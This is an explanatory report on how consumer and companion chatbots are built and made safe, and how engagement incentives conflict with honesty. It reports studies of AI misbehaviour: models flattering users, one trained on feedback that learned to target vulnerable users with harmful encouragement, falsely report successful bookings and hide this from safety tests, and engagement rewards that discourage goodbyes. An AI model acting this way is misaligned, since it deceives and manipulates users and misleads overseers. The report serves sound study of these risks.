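# How consumer chatbots are made safe, and where engagement conflicts with telling users they are talking to an AI

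## What a consumer chatbot is and where safeguards can be placed

A consumer chatbot is an AI product, offered directly to the public, that replies in ordinary language to what a user types or says. General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini help people look things up, write, plan and code. Companion chatbots offer an ongoing, human-like relationship with a character. Replika, launched in 2017, gives each user a single customisable friend or partner, while Character.AI lets users invent characters and publish them for others to talk to. The company that offers a chatbot to users is its operator. Some operators train their own model, and others rent one from another company, the developer.

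People come back to chatbots they enjoy talking to, so operators try to make them enjoyable. Regulators, parents and many users also expect a chatbot to be honest about being a machine, and to protect people who are young, distressed or attached to it. How far a chatbot can meet these expectations and still be enjoyable depends a good deal on how it is built.

### How a language model becomes a product

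A consumer chatbot runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. People wrote most of the training text, so a plausible reply is often the one a human would give, which can include claims of having had a childhood or slept badly.

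The developer then trains the model on preferred answers. Staff write example replies, human raters or other AI systems compare pairs of candidate answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. Most of how the model behaves toward users comes from this stage, including whether it answers truthfully when someone asks if it is human. The raters' preferences also affect how flattering the chatbot becomes and how hard users find it to leave.

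Once trained, a model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Before every reply, the operator's software assembles one long text containing the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which users rarely see), the persona (the name, character or role the model plays), some saved notes about the user, and the conversation so far. The model continues that text. When a companion chatbot asks a user how a sister's wedding went, it can do so because the software has pasted in a note from last month. The interface, including its avatar, voice and notifications, is outside the model, as are the account rules on who may sign up, at what age, and how long they may use the service.

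Lantern is an imaginary app whose users talk to a character named Nora. A small company runs the app on a model it rents from a large developer.

| Layer | A safeguard that fits there | Who controls it | How easily it comes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Leaving detailed self-harm instructions out of the training text | Developer | Lantern cannot undo it, though a user can paste the missing material into the chat |
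| Training on preferred answers | Rewarding a truthful answer to "are you human?" and a careful one to talk of suicide | Developer | Lantern cannot delete the habit but may override it with instructions; anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public |
| Filters on messages and replies | A second program that detects signs of suicide risk and replaces Nora's answer | Whoever runs the filter | Hard for Lantern if the filter runs on the developer's servers, trivial if it runs on Lantern's own |
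| System prompt and persona | An instruction that Nora never claims to be human or sulks when the user leaves | Lantern | One edit; users can sometimes talk the model out of it as well |
| Memory | Notes that the user can read and delete, with a limit on intimate details | Lantern | A change of settings |
| Interface | A label under Nora's name, a reminder to take a break, a button for a crisis line | Lantern | One app update |
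| Account rules | An age check, a daily time limit, no notifications at night | Lantern | A change of policy; a user can also give a false birth date or open a second account |

Lantern's managers could remove the system prompt and every safeguard below it in an afternoon. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about this in *Disclosure by Design* (2026). They point out that a label costs little to build, but that the company deploying the model can omit it, and that there may be no central platform for a regulator to audit. Users also stop noticing labels, and a phone call has no screen to display one. The researchers would rather the developer build honesty about being an AI into the model's own behaviour, through training or through filters that the operator cannot remove. This is more robust than a label, but in their tests a hostile system prompt could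 still suppress truthful answers almost entirely.

Developers also lack information that operators have. Lantern keeps the account records, so the developer of its model may not know that a user is fourteen or is in their fifth hour of chatting that day. Trained behavior therefore has to suit all users. Protections based on age or accumulated time depend on the operator, which is also best placed to switch them off.

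### How many people use each kind, and for what

General assistants have far more users than companion apps. Adam Fry, who heads consumer products at OpenAI, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026, about 200 million more than two months earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users, a hundredth of that number, but they spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. Both figures come from a sworn declaration that the company's chief executive filed in bankruptcy court in October 2026, as reported in Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026). A previous chief executive had spoken of 20 million monthly users and 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. The increase in average time may not mean that users became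 more absorbed, because the company phased out open-ended chat for under-18s from October 2025, and Rijo notes that the filing does not make clear whether the newer averages come from before or after that change. The service was still running at the time of the filing, but *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) warned that the company would wind the platform down if no buyer offered to continue it.

The rest of the companion market is harder to count. Replika's owner reported more than 40 million users in 2025 but did not say how many were active. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a tally of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022.

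How much of this use is emotional or social depends on whether one counts messages or people. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play 0.4%, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* quotes OpenAI's researchers calling the 1.9% "fairly small". Anthropic's estimate for Claude is similar, at 2.9% of conversations. Yet 1.9% of 2.5 billion daily messages is nearly 50 million, and a person who confides in a chatbot once a month adds very little to that share. Surveys of people give much larger numbers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that 16% of US adults have used AI for social companionship and 24% have used chatbots for mental health, while an estimated 8% of UK adults use AI for emotional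 purposes every week.

*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) reviews survey work which found that about two-thirds of US teenagers use chatbots and roughly three in ten do so daily. Another survey, of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, found that 72% had used an AI "companion" at least once and 52% did so regularly. The 72% is higher than the share who used any chatbot in the other survey, which suggests that many respondents counted general assistants as companions. The same survey found that 33% had used companions for social interaction and relationships, which covered friendship, romance, emotional support and practising conversation. This narrower figure is probably more useful here.

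Such confusion is understandable, because the line between the two kinds of product blurs in use. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people mostly do not go looking for emotional support from a chatbot. Someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who provoked it, and gets a sympathetic reply. The chatbot is available at midnight, when friends are asleep, and confiding in it carries no risk of embarrassment. A pleasant surprise of this sort changes where the person turns next time. (It also complicates the message counts above, since anyone sorting messages by topic could fairly file that exchange under writing.)

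Their main evidence is a study run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic, and asked at the start and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In the personal-topic group, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. With no set topic, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. The changes with non-personal topics were negligible. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, these are stated preferences, and people may not act on them. Still, the shift occurred with a general assistant that had no companion features and had not been instructed to act as a confidant, so safeguards that cover only products sold as companions will miss much of the problem they are meant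 to address.

### Why people respond socially to machines

Chatbots predate large language models. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each sentence for keywords, made swaps such as "my" to "your", and put the result into a template. If a sentence contained "mother", the program might print a request to hear more about the family, and when no keyword matched, it printed a stock phrase inviting the user to continue. It had no understanding of the conversation. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room.

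She knew what ELIZA was. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, offered an explanation for such behaviour in the 1990s under the heading "Computers Are Social Actors". According to the summary in *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023), people attribute their own human characteristics to a nonhuman agent, which sets off the social scripts they use with one another. These scripts run automatically, and Nass called the process ethopoeia. In experiments by Nass and colleagues, people applied gender stereotypes to computers based on a male or female synthetic voice, even a crude one.

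On this account, knowing that a chatbot is a machine does not stop the response, because the knowledge and the response have different causes. Users know it from a label, a news story or common sense, but they respond to cues in the conversation itself, such as a reply that fits what they have just said or a voice that softens at the right moment, and those cues are still there after they have read the label. Recent evidence is consistent with this. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' online discussions and found that they gave their exchanges emotional significance while knowing them to be artificial. Gausen and colleagues cite research in which synthetic speech created a stronger impression of a person than text did, even among people who knew the speech was synthetic.

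### Concealment, human-likeness and over-use

Warmth, memory and a consistent character make a conversation worth returning to, but people also use these cues to recognise another person. Operators can therefore seldom make a chatbot more engaging without also making it seem more human. Gausen and colleagues add that people who choose immersive role-play may not want reminders that the character is artificial, though they, or other users, may badly need one at another time.

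Human-likeness may benefit users as well as harm them. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 82 regular Replika users and 135 people who did not use it. On a scale from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), users rated the relationship's effect on their social interactions at 5.16 on average and its effect on their relationships with family and friends at 4.84, while non-users expected harm. In both groups, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also tended to think better of it. But the researchers recruited users through a Reddit forum for Replika enthusiasts, where people disappointed by the app are less likely to be found, and the correlation does not show whether human-likeness caused the benefits users reported.

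Arguments about chatbots often treat three complaints as one, though they call for different remedies. One is concealment, where the user believes, or has been led to believe, that they are talking to a human. Linky, one of the five companion apps that Rauh and colleagues tested, comes close to this because apparent humans send the user unprompted messages, as on a dating app. A truthful answer or a clear label directly addresses concealment.

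A chatbot can also be entirely honest about being an AI and still seem very human. Replika displays its character as an animated figure in a furnished room, with a diary that suggests the character has a life while the app is closed. A user may know that Replika is an AI and still grow attached to it, and that user would learn nothing new from another label. The important choice here is how human-like the operator makes the chatbot.

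A product can cause over-use, keeping people talking for longer than is good for them, without deceiving them or seeming human. HiWaifu, another of the five apps, shows a pop-up suggesting similar characters whenever the user closes a chat. A plain assistant that ends every answer by offering more help might have a similar but milder effect. Over-use is also the hardest of these complaints to establish, because two hours a day with a fictional character may be time well spent, as it might be with a novel. Better signs of trouble are that a person regrets the time, cannot cut it down, or gives up sleep and friends for it. Operators can measure time spent far more easily than regret, and they can sell that time to advertisers. Character.AI's monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to about $2.5 million in August 2026, when, Rijo reports, it made up close to half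 of the company's income.

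## Choosing what the chatbot is rewarded for

Before training a model on preferred answers, a developer has to decide how to score an answer. Paid raters can supply this score, called the reward signal, but they are slow and expensive. Users give feedback for free whenever they reply, leave, press a thumbs-up button or come back the next day. A developer that turns this feedback into a reward signal gets a model that suits its users, but the model may also flatter them or make it awkward to leave, since both can keep people writing.

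### How engagement enters a model

Chai Research's 2023 method is out of date, but it shows each step clearly. The company runs an app where people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) treated engagement as the main thing to optimise in a social chatbot. They started from GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland.

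They then collected examples of engaging and unengaging answers by looking at what users did next. An answer counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. Suppose K is 2 and a chat has six turns, each a user's message followed by the chatbot's answer. Answers 1 to 4 count as engaging because the user sent at least two more messages after each of them. Answers 5 and 6 do not, because only one message came after answer 5 and none after answer 6. Nobody has to read the answers to label them, and the company could draw on 50 million partial conversations.

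Next, a second and much smaller model learned to predict the label. If uᵢ is the user's i-th message, rᵢ the chatbot's answer to it, and yᵢ equals 1 when that answer counts as engaging, this reward model estimates

R(rᵢ) = P(yᵢ = 1 | rᵢ, u₁, …, uᵢ, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

which is the probability, given the conversation so far, that the user will send at least K more messages after this answer. When a user writes, the chatbot generates N candidate answers, and the software shows the one with the highest score:

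answer shown = argmax R(r), for r among the N candidates

This is best-of-N selection. It doesn't change the chatbot's weights, only which of its answers people see. Chai usually set N, the number of answers generated for each reply, at 4. Raising N from 4 to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but generating four times as many answers costs about four times as much.

The team measured success in two ways. Mean conversation length is the number of user messages per conversation, averaged over the set D of all conversations C:

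MCL = (1/|D|) × Σ |C|

The researchers used A/B tests to evaluate the method, giving randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the product. The method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised day-30 retention by more than 30%. Day-30 retention is the share of users who chat on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

Irvine and colleagues present the second gain as a result of the first, but their comparison of labels suggests the link is weak. Besides the label based on whether the user kept writing, they tried one based on the app's retry button, which replaces an answer the user dislikes. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

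| What the reward model predicts | Mean conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a replacement answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that did most to lengthen chats did least to bring people back a month later.

It also penalizes goodbyes. With K at 2, the last two answers of every conversation count as failures, whatever they contain. Suppose a user of Lantern, the imaginary app, tells Nora that it is late and they should sleep. "Good night, sleep well" will usually be one of the last two answers in a chat, so a reward model trained this way learns to score it low. "Wait, I never told you what happened at the lake" will often bring two more messages. Given both candidates, the software shows the second. Nobody at Lantern told Nora to keep users from leaving, and an auditor who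 read only the system prompt would find nothing wrong. An answer that completely settles a user's question also tends to score low, because the rule doesn't distinguish users who leave satisfied from users who leave bored.

The retry label does not penalise goodbyes. When a user reads "good night" and closes the app, the answer counts as good because the user did not ask for a replacement. This label alone raised retention about twice as much as the continuation label did, so an operator that cares about retention has a commercial reason to stop penalising goodbyes. Combining the two labels raised retention further, but the difference was smaller than the experiment's combined margin of error. An operator that wants to keep the continuation label could at least exclude the final answers of any chat in which the user said they were leaving.

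Chai's experiments did not test whether the extra conversation benefited users. GPT-J was also weak by present standards, so a good reward model had more room to improve on it than it would have with a current model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, a general assistant. It trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually marks a fault, but users also tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with changes to memory and training data, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to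 flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI decided to release the update. Engineers had built many versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and its praise was excessive. The team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

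OpenAI describes the warning more mildly. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was "slightly off", but their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style. The company also had no release test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers therefore weighed favourable numbers against a few people's impressions and went with the numbers. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

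The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about a day.

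But GG, the version OpenAI went back to, was sycophantic too. It dated from late March, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding, so GG again became the default for hundreds of millions of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of them fatal, and described the chatbot as a yes-man for some users through that spring and summer.

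OpenAI changed its methods. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. A few days later it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, try some updates on volunteers first, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI later let customers choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

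In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A growth target like this bears on how staff choose between candidate versions, the stage at which HH was approved, but it does not put thumbs-up ratings back into training.

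*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, autumn 2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, on the same 60 opening messages. In each message, a user leaned one way on a decision. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the study found no significant trend in either direction on this measure since 2024.

### Why average ratings can hide harm

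HH was sycophantic toward nearly everyone, so its users noticed within hours. A model that misbehaves with only a few people would be much harder to catch. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how such a model could arise. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, talk to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its answers. They trained it on the ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the cycle.

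Some of the simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the model learned to give it. Others were trying to book a ticket with a tool that had failed. They disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. The researchers then made the therapy-style setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model identified these users from cues in their background descriptions and encouraged them, but behaved properly with almost everyone else. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no worse than before training.

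The obvious remedies were disappointing. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, even when they made up three-quarters of it, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. This is arguably worse than doing nothing, because better scores can hide the problem. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model began to talk users out of their trips instead.

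The experiments used small models and artificial users that the researchers designed to reward bad answers. How many real people rate chatbots this way is unknown. Still, Williams and colleagues found the effect when only one user in fifty did so, and a group that small would barely change the average result of an A/B test across all users.

### What sycophancy does to users

The best-known experiments on this are about quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. The models also took the poster's side an average of 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

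The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half used a version that treated their actions as justified. Compared with the others, these people rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot higher for quality and trust, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. People described the flattering and unflattering versions as objective about equally often, so they did not seem to notice the flattery. The final version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

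The live experiment, however, compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and reproach, and there was no group without a chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann did include such a group, and their results are much more reassuring. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to divide an investment. Participants stated which way they were leaning and then either talked to a chatbot or did not. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had not used it. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic removed most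 of this convergence but did not drive people apart. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite of the main result.

Their explanation is that even slanted advice contains facts and counterarguments, and that people who know chatbots flatter allow for it. Consistent with this, participants who used AI at least weekly converged more. I do not expect this to carry over fully to quarrels, because deciding how much to give a stranger may be a moral choice, but it does not threaten a person's opinion of themselves as an argument with a sister might.

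Both experiments involved brief conversations, but the most alarming reports are about people who talked to a chatbot for weeks and came to believe, for instance, that they were living in a simulation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this might happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

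A user in the model is unsure whether vaccines are safe, and in fact they are. In each round she voices one of the two views, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth, and gives her one report. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever will most strengthen the view she just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one fact at random and reports it truthfully. She takes every report as honest and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. A report that points to danger multiplies her odds on danger by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5. Starting from even odds, she needs twelve more reports of danger than of safety to become over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral.

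This happened in half of the 10,000 simulated conversations with a wholly sycophantic chatbot, but almost never within 100 rounds with an impartial one. When the user voices a doubt by chance, the sycophantic chatbot reports something that confirms it, which makes her more likely to voice it again.

Making the chatbot truthful helped somewhat. An impartial chatbot reports a fact that points to danger 40% of the time. When a user has just voiced the false view, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can find at least one such fact among its two with probability 1 − (3/5)² = 64%. Selecting among true facts is therefore enough to push her belief in the wrong direction for as long as she keeps voicing that view. Warning the user also helped but did not remove the risk. A warned user works out from the replies how sycophantic the chatbot is and can recognise very heavy flattery, but rates of spiralling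 stayed above the impartial baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Even with truthfulness and warnings combined, the risk was still raised once π reached 0.2. For a warned user, selected truths were more dangerous than inventions, probably because they are harder to recognise as flattery.

The simulation can't be used to estimate how many people spiral, because Chandra and colleagues chose its settings for plausibility and did not fit them to data. It also doesn't contradict the decision experiment, since users can correct for flattery on average while an unlucky minority end up with beliefs far from the truth after a long conversation.

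Some people want affirmation from a chatbot and may have good reason to. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users found the praise irritating, and some compared their need for it to an addiction, but people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming answers. The paper concludes that eliminating sycophancy may be a mistake. Separating comfort from endorsement, as *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) recommends, resolves much of the disagreement. A chatbot can tell someone that a quarrel sounds painful without telling them that they were right.

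### What to measure instead

OpenAI defends counting return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", in the words of its spokesperson Hannah Wong. This argument has some merit, because people generally stop using tools that do not work, and a return visit takes more effort than a thumbs-up. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, people chose GPT-5.2 more often than the older GPT-4o, and they had also rated GPT-5.2 more useful. They were slightly less keen to have the extra-sycophantic version again.

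Other evidence suggests that people also return for approval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say they did so because it understood them best, and were no more likely than the others to credit it with the most useful advice. Heavy use is not a reliable sign of benefit either. In the month-long OpenAI study described earlier, people who chose to use the chatbot more were also lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but the conditions that the researchers assigned made no significant difference to either, according to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026). The link may exist because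 lonely people use chatbots more.

A return visit shows that a person values something about the product, but the operator has to look further to learn what. Retention figures improve when someone comes back each month with a tax question and also when someone comes back each night to hear that a former partner still loves them, but they fall when someone stops coming back because the chatbot solved their problem for good.

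OpenAI promised to give more weight to longer-term satisfaction, which is a better measure than ratings given seconds after an answer. That measure may still reward flattery if people remain pleased with the flattery a month later. Anderson and colleagues therefore propose that operators ask volunteers, days or weeks afterwards, whether they regret a decision or have made progress toward a goal, and also use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

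Such answers are hard to use for training. If a user reports in June that they feel worse than in May, it is unclear which of several hundred replies should get a lower score. Anderson and colleagues suggest three options, from least to most expensive. Developers could score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. They could train a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. Or they could wait for the actual outcomes and compare whole conversations.

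Follow-up surveys also raise privacy concerns, some users won't answer them, and a company that optimises for wellbeing must define it. To avoid paternalism, the researchers propose letting users turn on a "coach" that challenges them and that they can overrule when they disagree. This respects adults' choices, but the people who most want approval are probably the least likely to turn it on. Changing the default would reach them, but such changes are the most open to the charge of paternalism.

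Developers can already use sycophancy tests to block a release, and these tests need no follow-up with users. A tester can give each candidate model the same accounts of bad behaviour and count how often each one approves. The history of GPT-4o suggests setting a fixed limit, because a test that only compared each new version with the last would have accepted anything no more sycophantic than GG. The results of Williams and colleagues suggest adding simulated users who are lonely, gullible or in distress, and reading samples of the conversations the model trained on. Neither precaution would have helped much in April 2025 without a rule that a bad result outranks a good A/B test.

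### Does safety have to cost engagement?

In 2020, well before ChatGPT, Jing Xu and colleagues published *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, on chatbots that will talk about anything. How much user approval an operator loses by limiting sycophancy seems to depend on whether it is declining to add flattery or removing what is already there. Adding flattery to an ordinary 2026 model gains little. Participants in the decision experiment found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. But removing flattery can lower users' ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with chatbots of differing sycophancy. They rated the objective one 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic, and trusted it less than the ordinary version.

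Participants liked the objective chatbot less but talked to it for just as long, averaging 3.57 exchanges against 3.28 with the most sycophantic one. A single study session cannot show whether they would have come back the following week. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 suggests that some would not have, or at least that the company feared so.

Safeguards can also reduce engagement by slowing the chatbot down. Irvine and colleagues found that one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3% and two seconds by 6%. A filter that checks each answer before the user sees it will shorten conversations somewhat unless it is fast. The loss is small, and engineers can reduce it without making the chatbot less safe.

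How much an operator minds losing engagement depends on how it earns money. An operator that sells advertising, as Character.AI does, has more ad time to sell the longer users stay. Anderson and colleagues point out that charging by use also rewards continued interaction, even when less would be better for the user.

A flat subscription weakens this link. The subscriber pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand, while the operator pays for the computing power each message uses, so the most profitable customer is one who writes little and renews. But people may renew because they are attached to a character, as well as because the chatbot helps them. A former OpenAI researcher told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Whatever they charge,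 companies also want to show investors large user numbers. OpenAI was already selling subscriptions when it set its target for daily users.

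## Deciding how human the chatbot should seem

Two versions of Nora, the character in the imaginary app Lantern, could run on the same model with the same reward signal and still affect people differently. One is a text window with a friendly tone. The other has a face and a fictional sister in Leeds, remembers birthdays, and often asks users to stay a little longer. Lantern's designers choose each of these features, mostly in the persona and the interface, and could remove any one without changing the others.

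The best evidence on what such features do together comes from a trial that varied human-likeness like the dose of a drug. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, worked with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. They trained a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship: joking, showing emotion, claiming to have lived through things, taking a personal interest in the user. If h is the model's internal state as it composes a reply and v is the vector, the researchers replaced h with

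h′ = h + λv

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it warmer and more personal, and a negative one makes it colder and more formal. Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of λ between −1 and +1, and participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, yet they felt sadder when conversations with them ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. The effects peaked at λ = 0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaves like λ = 0.28, which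 means ordinary assistants are already somewhat relationship-seeking.

### A name, a face and a voice

A name gives people something to call the chatbot, and a face helps them tell one character from another in an app with thousands. Both also change how people treat the chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research in which human-like agents led consumers to disclose, trust and comply more. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika's animated character stood behind the subscription screen and expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it. An operator can keep the character without using it to encourage purchases.

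*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised test of voice, in the same 28-day ChatGPT trial of 981 people that produced the figures on preferring AI to humans. Each person was assigned text, a neutral professional voice or a more expressive one, and separately a kind of topic. People with the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, against 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Among people who used it for equally long, those with either voice ended the trial slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. This advantage faded with heavier use, and heavy users of the neutral voice, though not of the expressive one, socialised less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text.

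That second comparison is weaker than the first because it adjusts for how long people talked, which the voices affected. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can undo the benefit of random assignment. Still, the trial doesn't support the idea that a flatter voice is safer. People also disclosed more personal information in text than in speech, perhaps because they can type in public without being overheard.

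### Feelings and a life story

Many people find a character better company when it expresses feelings, and a character in a story would seem odd without them. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 human-like features in five companion apps. Of these, 61 implied inner states such as emotion or hunger, more than any other kind.

The danger is that users begin to look after the chatbot. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had judged relevant to teenagers. People who knew that their companion was artificial still described guilt and obligation toward it. Kirk and colleagues found that people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month rated AI in general 11 points higher on seeming conscious than people who used a relationship-avoiding version. The relationship-seeking group was also 5 points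 more inclined to think that AI really is conscious. A single conversation did not shift that belief.

IEEE 7014.1, an engineering standard on simulated empathy approved in February 2026, offers a useful distinction. According to a summary by the Emotional AI Lab, whose director chaired the working group, AI performs care but does not feel it, and design should never blur the two. "That sounds like an awful day" acknowledges the user's feelings and can stay in almost any product. "I've been aching for you since this morning" claims that the chatbot has feelings of its own, and the user can only respond to a need that does not exist.

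An invented biography raises a similar problem. Paradot gives its characters a job and a home city, as a dating profile would, and characters in the apps that Rauh and colleagues tested proposed going out for coffee or a walk. This is ordinary fiction within a role-play that the user has started, and a consistent past improves it, but outside a role-play the operator is telling a customer something false. Lantern could let Nora talk about her sister in Leeds during a story, but not when the user asks for advice about their own life.

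### Memory of confidences

Memory spares people from explaining a bereavement twice. Kirk and colleagues also randomised this feature, giving only some participants a model that could draw on their earlier chats. It had little effect on attachment and none on wellbeing, even though memory seems an obvious way to make a chatbot feel like a friend. Participants rated the model's memory at 84 out of 100 with the feature and 33 without, so they noticed it, but it moved their view of the AI only 3 points from "tool" toward "friend". Relationship-seeking versions seemed more personalised even to people whose model remembered nothing, so users may credit memory for some of the effect of warmth.

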